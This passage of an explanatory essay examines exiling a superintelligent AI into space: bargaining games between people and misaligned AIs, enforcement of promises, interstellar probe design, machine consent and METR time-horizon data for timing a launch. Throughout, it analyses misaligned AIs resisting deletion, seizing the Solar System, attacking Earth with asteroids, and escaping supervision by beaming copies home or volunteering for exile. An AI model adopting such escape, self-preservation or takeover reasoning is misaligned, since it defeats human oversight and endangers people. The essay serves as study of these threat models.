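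Soares saw another reason for a strong machine not to leave Earth alone. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could be a real rival. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same logic between civilisations, each of which might be happy to leave the universe empty but grabs it first because the others might. The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Soares that the machine could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every person. If so, people could live, but under the machine's permanent supervision.

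### Making the machine an offer

People could try to make a deal with the machine before it leaves, instead of letting it decide on its own how to treat them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, study such deals using a game between people and misaligned AIs about as capable as people. Each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | People ignore AIs | People attack AIs |
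|---|---|---|
| AIs ignore people | 3,000 each | AIs 0, people 5,000 |
| AIs attack people | AIs 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein see no easy way out of it under present law. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner can delete or reprogram it and has good reason to do so if the AI's aims are wrong. This gives the AI good reason to resist.

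One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer of 1,500 from people, who keep 3,500 while the AIs work for them. The AIs obey because they would get only 1,000 by fighting. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy both sides. The AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 2,999, and people could get 3,000 by ignoring the AIs.

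A promise to exile a machine instead of deleting it resembles a right of this kind. It protects the machine from the worst outcome but leaves people somewhat worse off, and they may later regret making it. Salib and Goldstein think AIs would doubt such promises, especially because people have a reason to attack before the AIs grow stronger.

They recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. People might then offer an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. Because both sides gain from each exchange, the expected value of future trade could exceed the value of an attack. They believe this could work even after AIs outperform people at everything, since AI labour might become too valuable to use on the jobs left to humans. Yudkowsky's example of horses suggests that this may not last. Sending AIs into deep space would also remove most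 of the small, frequent exchanges that are supposed to keep the peace.

People could instead promise a machine a fraction *x* of the Solar System if it leaves peacefully. Suppose the machine believes they will keep their word with probability *h*. If it tries to seize everything, it succeeds with probability *s* and is destroyed if it fails. A machine that values resources in proportion to their amount accepts the offer if *h* × *x* is greater than *s*. If it is offered half the Solar System and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that people will keep their word, it accepts as long as its chance of seizing everything is below 40 per cent. A machine that needed only one asteroid would accept far less.

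People would give up little by promising a machine space, because they use almost none of it. But having that space would also make the machine stronger. A machine with a 30 per cent chance of winning a conflict with humans today would take the offer, but after some decades with half the Solar System its chance might be 90 per cent, and the same calculation would no longer give it a reason to leave Earth alone.

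### Who would enforce the bargain

An ordinary contract works because a court can punish whoever breaks it. Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce an agreement between people and AIs not to destroy each other, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. A machine's promise never to return to Earth carries similar stakes.

Before the launch, people can change their minds and delete the machine. Once it is among the asteroids, they would find it very hard to take back what they gave it, so it has less reason to worry that they will break their promise. But the distance also makes the machine's own promise less reliable, as with de Garis's colony. If people held back part of what they promised, that would help only while the machine still depended on Earth.

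Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, finds that changes in power make bargains of this kind hard to keep. He also notes that AIs may have no cities or territory, so the two sides would lack the obvious limits, such as a border, that human enemies sometimes respect. Exile could supply a simple limit, such as a rule that the machine must stay beyond the Moon's orbit, and telescopes could detect many violations. This is an advantage over sharing a planet, though someone would still have to defend the border.

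In principle, the machine could make itself unable to break a promise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that a country whose growing strength invites a first strike could credibly commit to stay weak or to compensate its neighbour. The group's later *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes hypothetical AIs that place verifiable limits on their future conduct and check each other's commitments through a server they both trust.

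Two AIs that can read each other's code might manage this. But people can't read a present-day model's aims from its weights, and they would also have to trust that the limits survived every change the machine made to itself after launch. A powerful third party could enforce the limits, but it would probably have to be another superintelligence. People would then need a reason to trust that one, and if they had such a reason, they could have built the first machine the same way.

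### Letting the machine choose to go

One minor, untested forum proposal is to make leaving Earth so attractive that a superintelligence would choose to go. Its author calls this a "Plan B" in case alignment fails. People would connect the machine to advanced spacecraft and give it a first route into space, and its appetite for resources would then lead it to leave. The author compares Earth to a small, crowded room and space to an endless expanse, and asks which one an intelligent being would pick.

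Unlike a person, a machine that wants as many resources as possible could send a copy of itself into space and keep another running on Earth. The same desire for resources that draws it away from Earth also gives it a reason to come back for the sunlight. Sending a machine into space would work if it liked space and was indifferent to everything it left behind, but people would have to hand over the spacecraft before they knew whether the machine was like that.

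An offer of this kind might still prevent a fight that neither side wanted, because the machine could leave unharmed instead of fighting for its survival. This depends on the machine believing the offer, which brings back the problem of promises. The benefit may also last only until the machine is strong enough to want more.

### The dangers of going into space at all

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Settlements on different worlds would grow apart and might fight, with weapons that can affect whole planets. He would keep space activity focused on Earth's needs and put off colonising other worlds.

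His warning about asteroids applies fully to an exiled machine. A rock 500 metres across that hits Earth at 20 kilometres per second releases as much energy as about 8,000 megatons of TNT, some 150 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A machine in the asteroid belt would have many such rocks and could attack without coming near Earth. Astronomers might see a large asteroid change course years before impact, but stopping it would take a space industry at least as capable as the machine's.

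Launching a single small probe out of the Solar System would add little to these dangers. They become serious when the machine has mines, factories and engines, or when people build a large space industry to send machines away. The argument that the machine would leave Earth alone depends on it having this industry, because a machine that can't use the resources in space has no reason to prefer them to Earth.

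### Moving people away instead

Some people would send humans into space instead of machines. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI "could outsmart us all" and called for self-sustaining colonies on other worlds, as the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reported. He thought a disaster on Earth was nearly certain within the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, with AI, nuclear war and engineered viruses among the possible causes. Garrett's plan for settlements on several planets has a similar purpose.

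Elon Musk has presented Mars as a refuge from AI in particular. According to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article by the journalist Maureen Dowd, he said this to Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who replied that AI would simply follow people to Mars. Hassabis was joking in a private conversation, but he identified the plan's main weakness.

A colony on Mars would need computers to make air, grow food and run its power supply, and the colonists would want news and software from Earth. A hostile program could arrive by radio within minutes. The colonists could refuse all contact, but they would then have to make every chip and write every program themselves. Even complete isolation would not protect them from a machine that enclosed the Sun. Mars intercepts only about a tenth as much sunlight as Earth, but by Yudkowsky's argument the machine would have no more reason to spare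 Mars than Earth.

The plan also leaves nearly everyone behind. About 130 million people are born each year, so a fleet that took a million emigrants a year would carry less than 1 per cent of that number. A colony could save the human species from a disaster confined to Earth, such as an epidemic, but it offers very little to the people who stay.

Refugees could flee to another star. Armstrong and Sandberg think a group might escape a dominant power by leaving for a distant galaxy so fast that nobody noticed its direction in time to catch it. Over shorter distances, a head start doesn't last. If a ship leaves at half the speed of light and a pursuer follows ten years later at 99 per cent of it, the pursuer catches up about ten years after setting out. The refugees could scatter in many directions, hoping to overwhelm the search. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that a power that wanted to prevent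 this would send its own probes everywhere before anyone tried to leave.

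## Intelligent probes in interstellar mission studies, from 2018

Refugees travelling to another star would have to live aboard for decades, even in a very fast ship. Many engineers who study such flights would rather send machines to explore, and they want those machines to think for themselves. Someone who wanted to get rid of a dangerous machine could use the same kind of spacecraft, but would have to leave out much of what makes it a good explorer.

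### Why planners want a capable machine on board

Present-day probes can manage with limited intelligence because people on Earth can help them. According to Physics World, the Mars rover Perseverance stops at intervals to take stereo images and choose the best way forward. When something unexpected happens, a probe usually stops or enters a "safe mode" and waits for instructions. A probe at Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth.

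Hein, a space engineer, and Baxter, a science fiction novelist, describe what a probe would have to do on its own. It would approach a pair of stars that circle each other, steer into a complicated orbit, release smaller probes and coordinate their reports to Earth. Astronomers could study the planets before launch, but equipment would still break down and the probe would encounter things nobody had predicted.

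People would also grow old on the way. In BBVA OpenMind's *Interstellar Travel and Post Humans*, the British astronomer Martin Rees claims that a journey to another star would take longer than a human lifetime, even with futuristic engines. This overstates the time needed to reach the nearest star, Proxima, which would take 35 years at the speed Freitas planned for, 12 per cent of the speed of light. But Hein and Baxter estimate that carrying one person between stars would require a mass of about 100 tonnes. Even within the Solar System, Rees and Goldsmith argue in *The End of Astronauts*, robots can explore better than astronauts for far less money and without risking lives.

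Tremper (2026) writes in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI still lacks the intelligence it has in science fiction to deal with the unknown and keep human travellers safe.

### Four kinds of probe

Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes into four types by what people would want from them. One of these, the "Philosopher", sets its own research programme.

| Type | Mission | What the AI must be able to do |
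|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a planned study of a system that astronomers already know | Recognise images and signals, make standard spare parts |
| Philosopher | Plan and carry out its own research | Form hypotheses and test them |
| Founder | Build homes for people, and perhaps raise the first settlers from embryos | Find and process ore, design, build and test large structures |
| Ambassador | Speak for humanity to another civilisation | Translate unknown languages, hold a conversation, make ethical and political judgements |

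A Philosopher needs all the Explorer's abilities, and a Founder or an Ambassador needs all the Philosopher's. But Hein and Baxter think most uses do not require general intelligence. They think a set of narrow programs, each very good at one task, could do the work, with the Founder as the most likely exception. If they are right, people can explore other stars without launching the kind of machine that supporters of exile fear, so exploration is little reason to build one.

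To compare the probes, Hein and Baxter borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For every combination of environment and goal, it multiplies three numbers, and then it adds up the results:

intelligence = sum of (weight of the environment × weight of the goal × expected success)

With equal weights, a machine that scores 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as a specialist that scores 0.4 on one. Hein and Baxter claim that an Explorer's total falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like the Solar System, because all the examples it learned from came from there. This is probably too pessimistic, since a program can be partly right in an unfamiliar place.

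The measure would be a poor guide to when a machine should leave Earth. It counts success at any goal, so a misaligned machine can score as highly as a well-behaved one. It is also a single total, so a machine might score below people overall and still be better than anyone alive at a dangerous skill such as breaking into computers.

For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter suggest a Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber. It rewrites part of its own program only after it has proved that the change will bring more reward. Because it judges every change by its present aims, it would usually have reason to keep them, so they might not gradually fade in the way Moravec predicted for the laws built into his robot companies. But if its makers had defined the reward badly, it would pursue the wrong aim more and more effectively.

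Hein and Baxter leave open how to keep a machine that can change its own aims from doing harm. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) asks whether such a probe could endanger its creators. One Centauri Dreams reader thought the Philosopher was the most dangerous probe for this reason, and did not want it throwing "light-speed rocks" back at Earth.

### What the machine would weigh

In an earlier design, Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, identified three limits on a spacecraft that carries a powerful AI: how much power the computers need, how much the craft can generate and how much heat it can get rid of. The 2018 study turns these into a mass for a probe launched between 2050 and 2060:

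1. An AI as capable as a person needs as much computing as a simulated human brain, which Hein and Baxter take to be 10²⁰ operations a second.
2. By 2050, a kilogram of computer performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the computers weigh 40 tonnes.
3. They use about 100 megawatts. Solar cells that produce one kilowatt per kilogram add 100 tonnes.
4. The power turns into heat, and radiators that shed one kilowatt per kilogram add another 100 tonnes.
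5. Everything else weighs half as much as the computers, or 20 tonnes.

The total is 260 tonnes, not counting the engines and their fuel. Project Daedalus allowed for a payload of 450 tonnes, so the AI would fit.

These figures could be wrong by a very large factor. The second step assumes that computers will be 100,000 times better than the supercomputer Hein and Baxter started from. Without that improvement, the computers alone would weigh four million tonnes. The first step is at least as uncertain. De Garis estimated that the brain performs only 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would cut the computers' mass to four kilograms. Present AI models don't simulate brains, and a real brain runs on about 25 watts. The estimate shows that the idea isn't absurd, but it is too uncertain to use in budgeting for an exile.

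If computers kept improving at the same rate until 2090, the payload might shrink to about a kilogram. Hein and Baxter point out that planners could then keep postponing the launch, because a later probe would always be lighter and cheaper. People who feared that a machine was about to surpass them could not wait for a lighter probe.

The need for power also affects where a machine would be dangerous. Hein and Baxter would switch the AI off between stars, where its panels get no sunlight, and a simpler system would presumably have to steer. The machine becomes dangerous again when the craft reaches a star and the panels start working. In the weak sunlight near Neptune, panels built to supply 100 megawatts near Earth would produce only about 110 kilowatts. The machine would have to run very slowly unless it had a reactor or could build one. A dark location may therefore be better for containment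 than a more distant one near a star.

### What an explorer needs and an exile should lack

The two purposes call for nearly opposite spacecraft.

| Feature | Machine sent to explore | Machine sent into exile |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Fast, in both directions | None, or a very slow one |
| Repair | Robots and a store of parts | As little as possible |
| Manufacturing | Spare parts, new instruments, perhaps more probes | None |
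| Its own program | Free to adapt to what it finds | Fixed, if anyone can ensure that |
| Power | Plenty, close to a star | Little |
| Brakes | Needed for a long visit | Better left out |

The radio link matters most because of a mission that Hein and Baxter call the "Traveling AI". After exploring a star system, the AI sends a copy of itself home or to another probe at the speed of light. Engineers could also send newer software to the probe. This is an efficient way for explorers to travel, and it would also give an exiled machine a way back if someone on Earth received the copy and ran it.

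A slow link would make it much harder for the machine to transmit itself. Suppose its weights fill one terabyte. At a million bits a second, it could send them in about three months. At a thousand bits a second, it would need about 250 years, although it could still send people reports at a rate of one page of text every 16 seconds. This limit holds only as long as the machine can't build a faster transmitter or write a much smaller version of itself.

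Repair is harder to leave out, because supercomputers on Earth need constant maintenance and Hein and Baxter expect the probe to need it too. They suggest robots that replace faulty modules from a store. Such robots might also build things their makers never wanted, but without them the probe will eventually break down. Hein and Baxter cite "Long Shot", a 1972 story by Vernor Vinge in which an AI called Ilse spends 10,000 years flying to Alpha Centauri. Her parts fail one after another until she forgets what she was sent to do, and only a backup memory saves the mission.

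Designers face the same choice with the brakes. At 12 per cent of the speed of light, a craft that can't slow down would cross a region as wide as Neptune's orbit in less than three days. The machine would have useful sunlight for a few days and then none for thousands of years, which would contain it about as well as switching it off.

### Natural travellers and children

Rees is more hopeful about machines in space. In his chapter for BBVA OpenMind, he calls interplanetary and interstellar space the "preferred arena" for nonbiological brains, which need no biosphere and could mine moons and asteroids to build enormous structures. He would also regulate genetic and cyborg technology on Earth but wish pioneers in space good luck in using it on themselves. This resembles Moravec's rule for ex-humans, except that Rees does not propose to expel anyone.

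In the same chapter, he imagines a dangerous network that gets into the internet and treats people as an encumbrance. But he expects machines to go into space because it suits them, and he proposes no way to remove a dangerous one. In *Μάρτιν Ρις*, an undated interview with the Greek journalist Manolis Andriotakis, he even dismissed the idea that computers will destroy everything as pure science fiction.

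The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb goes further and wants people to launch such machines as humanity's heirs. In Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that humanity may destroy itself within centuries and will be remembered only if it has sent lasting relics into space. He suggests that AI systems could carry our goals into the universe "as if they were our children". In The Debrief's *AI Intelligent Adaptation or Barbarian Duplication*, he calls them "our technological kids". He also says in *Scientific American* that people will need to be cautious once AI outsmarts them, but does not say what they should do.

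Neither view is a containment plan, and Loeb's is nearly the opposite. In an email reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he suggests sending the machines to habitable planets, where they could reproduce with 3D printers. He relies on first educating them in our values, as parents educate their children. That education is a form of alignment, and if it failed, the machines would already have a planet and the means to multiply. The comparison with parenting also makes the task look easier than it is, because children already share their parents' nature before their education starts.

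### What its makers would owe it

Loeb uses the comparison with children to encourage pride. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) use it to argue that people would have duties to the AIs they create. They argue that an AI deserves similar consideration to people if it does not differ from them in any morally relevant way. Having made the AI would not reduce what we owe it, and we would probably owe it more than we owe a human stranger, roughly as a parent owes more to a child.

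For a machine sent far away, these duties would presumably include providing enough power to think, a means of repair and perhaps someone to talk to. A safe exile should lack all of these. Rees asks whether we should feel guilty if our robots are frustrated or bored, and we would have good reason to if we left a machine alone for thousands of years. Switching it off for the journey would prevent the boredom, but not the loneliness after it was switched back on.

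The concern about loneliness applies only if the machine is conscious. Rees told Andriotakis that a machine could be highly intelligent without being conscious, and that this affects whether it should have rights and whether we should welcome being replaced by it. The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in Nautilus in 2016, thought companies might deliberately avoid building conscious machines, partly for fear of being accused of robot slavery. If they succeeded, people could exile a machine without wronging it, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a machine is conscious.

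In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) calls the result a catastrophic moral dilemma. If we treat something whose personhood is in doubt as a person, we may sacrifice real human interests for something that has no interests, but if we don't, we may do it a terrible wrong.

Exile into deep space might protect people while letting the machine survive, but whether it is a real solution depends on what the machine is given. Power, spare parts and a radio would give it a life of some kind rather than a slow death. But the same equipment that makes exile more decent also makes it less safe for people.

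In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) advise avoiding the dilemma by not creating machines whose moral status is unclear. That is sensible advice before anyone builds such a machine, but it comes too late once people are discussing where to send one.

### Whether it could agree to go

Before sending an intelligent machine into deep space, the obvious step is to ask it whether it wants to go. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) expects interstellar exploration to demand "consensual work with beings we create", even if we never learn whether they are conscious. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025) calls it logical to send AI robots to colonise space if we accept that they are people, because they are so well suited to it. But if they are people, their suitability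 isn't enough to justify sending them, because they might not want to go.

Sannah III, the starship mind in Baxter's story "Star Call", is flying to Alpha Centauri to build a station that will help later ships slow down. She wants to go and considers this a worthy cause. She also says she was the keenest of the four copies to volunteer, which makes her consent look better than it is. If each copy of a machine has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to a one-way trip, and the makers create 300 copies, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will agree. That copy may be sincere, but the makers have arranged to get the answer they wanted, and they still have to decide what to do with the other 299.

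Makers could also design a machine to be willing to go on its mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. Its designers have given it values that put the mission first, and it will die in ecstasy. It knows all this and believes it has chosen freely. The philosopher Steve Petersen, whom they discuss, has defended creating willing servants if they enjoy the work and their desires would survive careful reflection, but his defense does not extend to suicidal ones.

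Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree, and imagine a second spacecraft to explain why. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, encounters other values and eventually decides to become a solar scientist. By the time it dives, it may be identical to Sun Probe except in its memories. They think its choice is more fully its own because it had a real chance to choose something else. They conclude that any AI able to reflect on its values should have time to explore and perhaps change them.

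Even if the two probes reason in the same way at launch, their histories matter, because a history is the only evidence that a probe's desires would survive reflection, as Petersen requires. Sun Probe has no history, so its makers are guessing that its desires would survive.

Schwitzgebel's short story *Passion of the Sun Probe* shows how little a consent procedure might help. Controllers must obtain the probe's "freely given, informed consent" and offer it a home on an asteroid instead of its mission to the Sun. The probe answers so fast that they doubt it has thought about the offer. It then calculates that it would be 18.2 times happier on the asteroid but says it still prefers the Sun, and the controllers accept its answer. The procedure has confirmed that the probe is informed and willing, but not that anyone gave it the chance to want something else. An earlier probe that did choose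 the asteroid sits there alone and wonders whether its kind are slaves who can't imagine any other life.

A machine facing exile would be in a worse position than either probe. If it will be deleted unless it agrees to go, it is agreeing under threat. The controllers in the story offer a real alternative, an asteroid with metals and nuclear fuel, but people trying to contain a machine would refuse it those resources. Genuine consent also takes time. Second Probe needed a whole upbringing, and the short interval before the launch might not allow for one. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that a machine free to change its values would be less useful and more dangerous, and suggest it might be wiser never to build one.

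Even people who don't care about the machine's rights have reason to worry about its consent. A misaligned machine might want to leave because nobody could supervise it afterwards, so freely given consent could still be a bad sign. If people choose the most eager volunteer, as they did with Sannah III, they may be choosing the copy that has the most to gain from escaping supervision.

### Strangers at the other end

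The machine could not consent on behalf of anyone it met. Hein and Baxter address this concern with their Ambassador probe, which would have orders not to harm another civilisation or endanger ours, for example by revealing where Earth is. They want a public debate and an agreed policy before anyone launches one.

They also argue that the Ambassador could never prove in general that a more advanced alien AI was safe. Like the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, this rules out a guarantee but not a well-founded opinion. They are less convincing when they say that two such minds would probably not cooperate because their goals would almost certainly differ. People with different goals cooperate all the time, for example when they trade.

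Schneider worried about the same meeting from Earth's side. She opposed sending strong signals to the stars, because even one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic, and its AI might be the most dangerous thing about it. But she thought a ban on our own AI in space would be premature. She expected that by the time people could send such machines to explore, they would either have lost control of AI or have learned to make it safe. She left out the case that exile is meant for, in which people still control AI but don't expect to keep that control.

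In that case, the people launching the machine would be doing to others what Schneider feared others might do to us. It is quite likely that nobody lives near any one target star, but the launchers would know much less about that than about the machine they had just decided was too dangerous to keep. They could reduce the risk to strangers by aiming the craft away from every nearby star, but its solar panels would then never have any light to use.

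## Whether the launch could be timed, on the evidence of 2025 and 2026

A machine would have to be launched after it counts as intelligent but before it surpasses people. In that interval, people would have to find out how capable it is before they could decide that it is too dangerous to keep. Decades would leave plenty of time to build a spacecraft, but a few months would not. Results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long the interval might be, but they also make it harder to say where it begins and ends.

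### Uneven abilities

The best systems of 2026 surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of work and fall short of ordinary professionals at others. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture used in a common example of a misaligned machine. The same post calls AI systems remarkably bad at writing.

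OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports a similar spread. The company's AI agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a new model, 35 per cent of those that involved starting the training, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

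This unevenness is a serious problem for the plan, because there may never be a day when a machine is generally intelligent but not yet better than humans at anything. Suppose a machine passes the human level at programming in 2026 and at judging which research is worth doing in 2029. If people launch it when it first matches them at anything, they send away a useful tool that still depends on them. If they wait until it matches them at everything, they launch a machine that has been better than them at programming for three years.

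A single overall score does not solve this. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 differs little on this measure from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, while GPT-5.2 could complete tasks that take about six hours, or about ninety times as long.

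### How to measure a time horizon

Those figures of four minutes and six hours are time horizons. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. It says nothing about how long the model itself works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

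1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes an average of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
3. Each model attempts every task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

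The suite contains about 230 tasks, and METR (2026) gives the curve as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). The table shows the results for a model with a 16-hour horizon.

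| Length of the task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours, a working week | 29% |
| 160 hours, a working month | 9% |

This curve does not show when the machine overtakes people. An employer who needs 99 per cent reliability would trust it with only ten minutes of work. Someone worried about sabotage would look at the bottom row. If the machine can attempt a month-long project 20 times without penalty, and each attempt is independent, it has an 85 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

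In practice, a machine's repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed group. People therefore can't work out what a machine could do if it kept trying from its average success rate at each task length. They would need to know which tasks it can do.

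A time horizon is also not a measure of intelligence. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares the models with someone new to a project, not with an expert who knows it well. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with another agent. This matters for the exile plan, which exists because people might one day have to compete with the machine.

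### Figures beyond sixteen hours

METR's original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) said the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

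In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it was running out of the second kind, even though it had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The measurements are also less reliable because human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

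METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. People who planned to launch when AI reached a particular level could therefore think they had a year left when AI had already passed it.

The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would make the date on which a model crossed a given threshold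 nearly five months earlier or later.

Even with perfect measurements, the same proportional increase in the horizon would not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

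METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

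### Progress at work and in forecasts

AI's results on real work are less dramatic than its benchmark results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at the same rate on four-hour tasks.

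OpenAI's figures also show that the pace depends on the success rate required. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's formula to these two groups, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate at which it would double every 19 months.

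This is a rough calculation from two points per month, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Still, it explains how people looking at the same company can disagree so much about how fast AI is improving. AI became much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. The slower figure is more relevant to deciding whether to replace an employee, and the faster one to deciding whether to launch a dangerous machine, since a machine may need to succeed only once.

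Other evidence points to faster progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimated in a report of 5 November that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If better AI speeds up work on its successor, the period available for a launch will get shorter as that period approaches.

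Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also calls for far more and better evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The case for an interval of only months is therefore serious but unproven.

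Forecasts have also been wrong in ways that would disrupt a launch schedule. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, she thought this guess was much too low.

### A timetable for a spacecraft

NASA selected New Horizons, its mission to Pluto, in November 2001 and launched it in January 2006, about 50 months later. Suppose people select a mission to carry an AI away on the day they decide the AI is intelligent, and its successors on Earth keep improving while engineers build the craft. If horizons double every four months throughout, there is time for 12.5 doublings:

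2^(50 ÷ 4) = 2^12.5 ≈ 5,800

If the system selected for the mission could do one day's work, its successors at launch would be able to do about 23 years' work. This illustrates how much faster software advances than spacecraft projects do. It is not a forecast, because the trend may not last four years and a 23-year horizon might not mean anything. The engineers could load the original model instead of its successors, but by then they would have more serious concerns than that model.

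The arithmetic changes a great deal with a rocket already waiting or with slower progress. If a system counts as intelligent at horizon *A* and surpasses people at horizon *B*, and horizons double every *d* months, then

interval for launch = *d* × log₂(*B* ÷ *A*)

The plan is feasible only if this period is longer than the time needed to recognise the machine, agree on what to do and launch the rocket. The table is based on a guess that *B* is 100 times *A*. It compares a new spacecraft with a waiting one that needs three months of preparation.

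| Time per doubling | Growth in 50 months | Growth in 3 months | Interval for launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5,800-fold | 1.7-fold | 27 months |
| 7 months | 141-fold | 1.3-fold | 47 months |
| 19 months | 6-fold | 1.1-fold | 10½ years |
| 5 years | 1.8-fold | 1.04-fold | 33 years |

With a new spacecraft, the launch comes too late in the first two rows and in time in the other two. With a rocket waiting, it could come in time in all four, provided people notice when the interval starts. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and its investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. A government would also need time to debate the results.

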